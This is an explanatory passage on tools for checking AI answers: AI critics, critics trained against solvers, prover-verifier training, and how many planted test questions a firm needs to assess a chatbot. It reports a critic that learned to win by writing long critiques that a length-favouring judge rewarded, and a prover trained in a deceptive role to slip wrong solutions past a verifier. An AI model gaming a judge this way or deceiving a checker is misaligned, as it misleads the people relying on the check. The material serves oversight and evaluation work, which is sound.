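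The researchers tried five combinations of models and compared each with having the first model defend its solution alone. In three, the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge still rejected right solutions about as often. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer can test for both problems before relying on a critic.

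Critics can help people too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers inserted bugs into programs, and AI critics found many more of them than paid contractors did, although the contractors typically spent 50 minutes on a task. Some contractors lacked the knowledge the program required, much like a buyer who cannot code.

Judging a critic requires counting its false alarms as well as the errors it catches, because a critic that objected to every line would catch every error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. But Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when a buyer combines reviewers. If five reviewers each independently object to 10% of sound passages, about 41% of sound passages will draw at least one objection.

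The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Omissions were also common in notes from Ontario's AI scribes, and they are probably the mistakes buyers most need help spotting.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well human experts could check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had made some of the ratings wrong on purpose. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, if one rating in ten were wrong, experts reviewing 1,000 ratings would raise 44 justified objections and 90 unjustified ones. A non-expert buyer could not sort these out alone.

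### Paying the critic to win

A critic with no stake in the result may check carelessly or criticise too gently. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems against a critic with opposing rewards. A judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. With the critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at about 75%, only 2 percentage points higher than without one. The critic helped more by keeping accuracy near its peak as training continued.

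This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critic learned to write long critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic too little room to explain a complicated mistake.

### Answers written for a weaker checker

Critiques and debates help a judge with an answer that already exists. Prover-verifier training, which Kirchner and colleagues tried in 2024, changes how a model writes its answers in the first place. It works in rounds:

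1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the deceptive role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier trains again on solutions from both roles, so that the same tricks stop working.

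After several rounds, the developer keeps the helpful version. The deceptive version is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses before the helpful one can exploit them. Elasky and colleagues point out that the method aims to make the reasoning easier to follow, which does not ensure that the conclusion is true.

The helpful model ended up somewhat less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, because it got less credit for correct solutions that the verifier could not follow. A buyer might still prefer it because its answers are easier to check. Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 problems but a weaker checker can confirm only 50 of its solutions, while another solves 70 and the checker can confirm 65. A buyer who acts only on confirmed answers would get more use from the second model.

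### Using these aids in a purchase

The tax firm could ask a second model to criticise the chatbot's answers. A rival company's model would be better than one supplied by the vendor, who has a reason to choose a lenient critic. The firm could tell the model to look for faults and give it a strict word limit. It could also pay an accountant a fixed sum for each fault found, but only if a second accountant confirms the fault, so that the firm doesn't reward false alarms.

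The critic and the person judging also need the evidence. For a tax question, this means the relevant passages of the law, with software to check that each quotation is genuine. The critic should work from those passages and the full answer, not from the answering AI's account of its own work, which can mislead an AI reviewer. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only relevant paragraphs accepted the fewest wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so the person judging should be able to open the full text with one click.

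Only a developer can do prover-verifier training, but a small buyer can ask whether people like its own staff have tried to check the model's answers, and how many wrong answers they accepted.

The firm still needs some questions with known answers to find out whether its critic is any good, and whether its staff judge better with the critic than without it.

### What 50 planted questions can detect

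Suppose the firm pays an accountant to write 50 questions like those its staff ask, each with a known answer. The firm decides in advance to accept the chatbot if it makes no more than two mistakes. Staff slip the test questions in among their ordinary ones, and the accountant marks the replies. The firm needs the accountant only for this test, not to check every answer the chatbot gives.

| Chatbot's true error rate | Mistakes expected in 50 answers | Chance of seeing at least one | Chance of passing |
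|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 1 | 64% | 92% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% | 54% |
| 10% | 5 | over 99% | 11% |

The test usually rejects a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten, but it passes one that is wrong one time in twenty slightly more than half the time. Even a perfect score would let the firm rule out only error rates above 5.8%, because a chatbot with that rate has a 5% chance of answering all 50 questions correctly. If the chatbot made five mistakes, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

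Fifty questions are also too few to choose between two decent products. If one chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and another 10%, the worse one will do at least as well in 22% of such tests. The firm would need 299 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake from a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time.

The firm can use the same questions to test the critic. The accountant writes a wrong answer to 25 of them and a right answer to the other 25, and the firm counts how many wrong answers the critic catches and how many right ones it objects to. Staff can then judge similar sets with and without the critic's comments. Twenty-five answers of each kind would be enough to identify a useless critic but too few to tell a good one from a slightly better one.

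The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Some should leave out a fact that the chatbot needs to ask about, and some should include a mistaken belief for it to correct. If only 10 of the 50 concern payroll, a chatbot that answers all 10 correctly could still get up to 26% of payroll questions wrong. The firm should also write new questions after each major update, because a vendor that has seen the old ones can train its chatbot to answer them.
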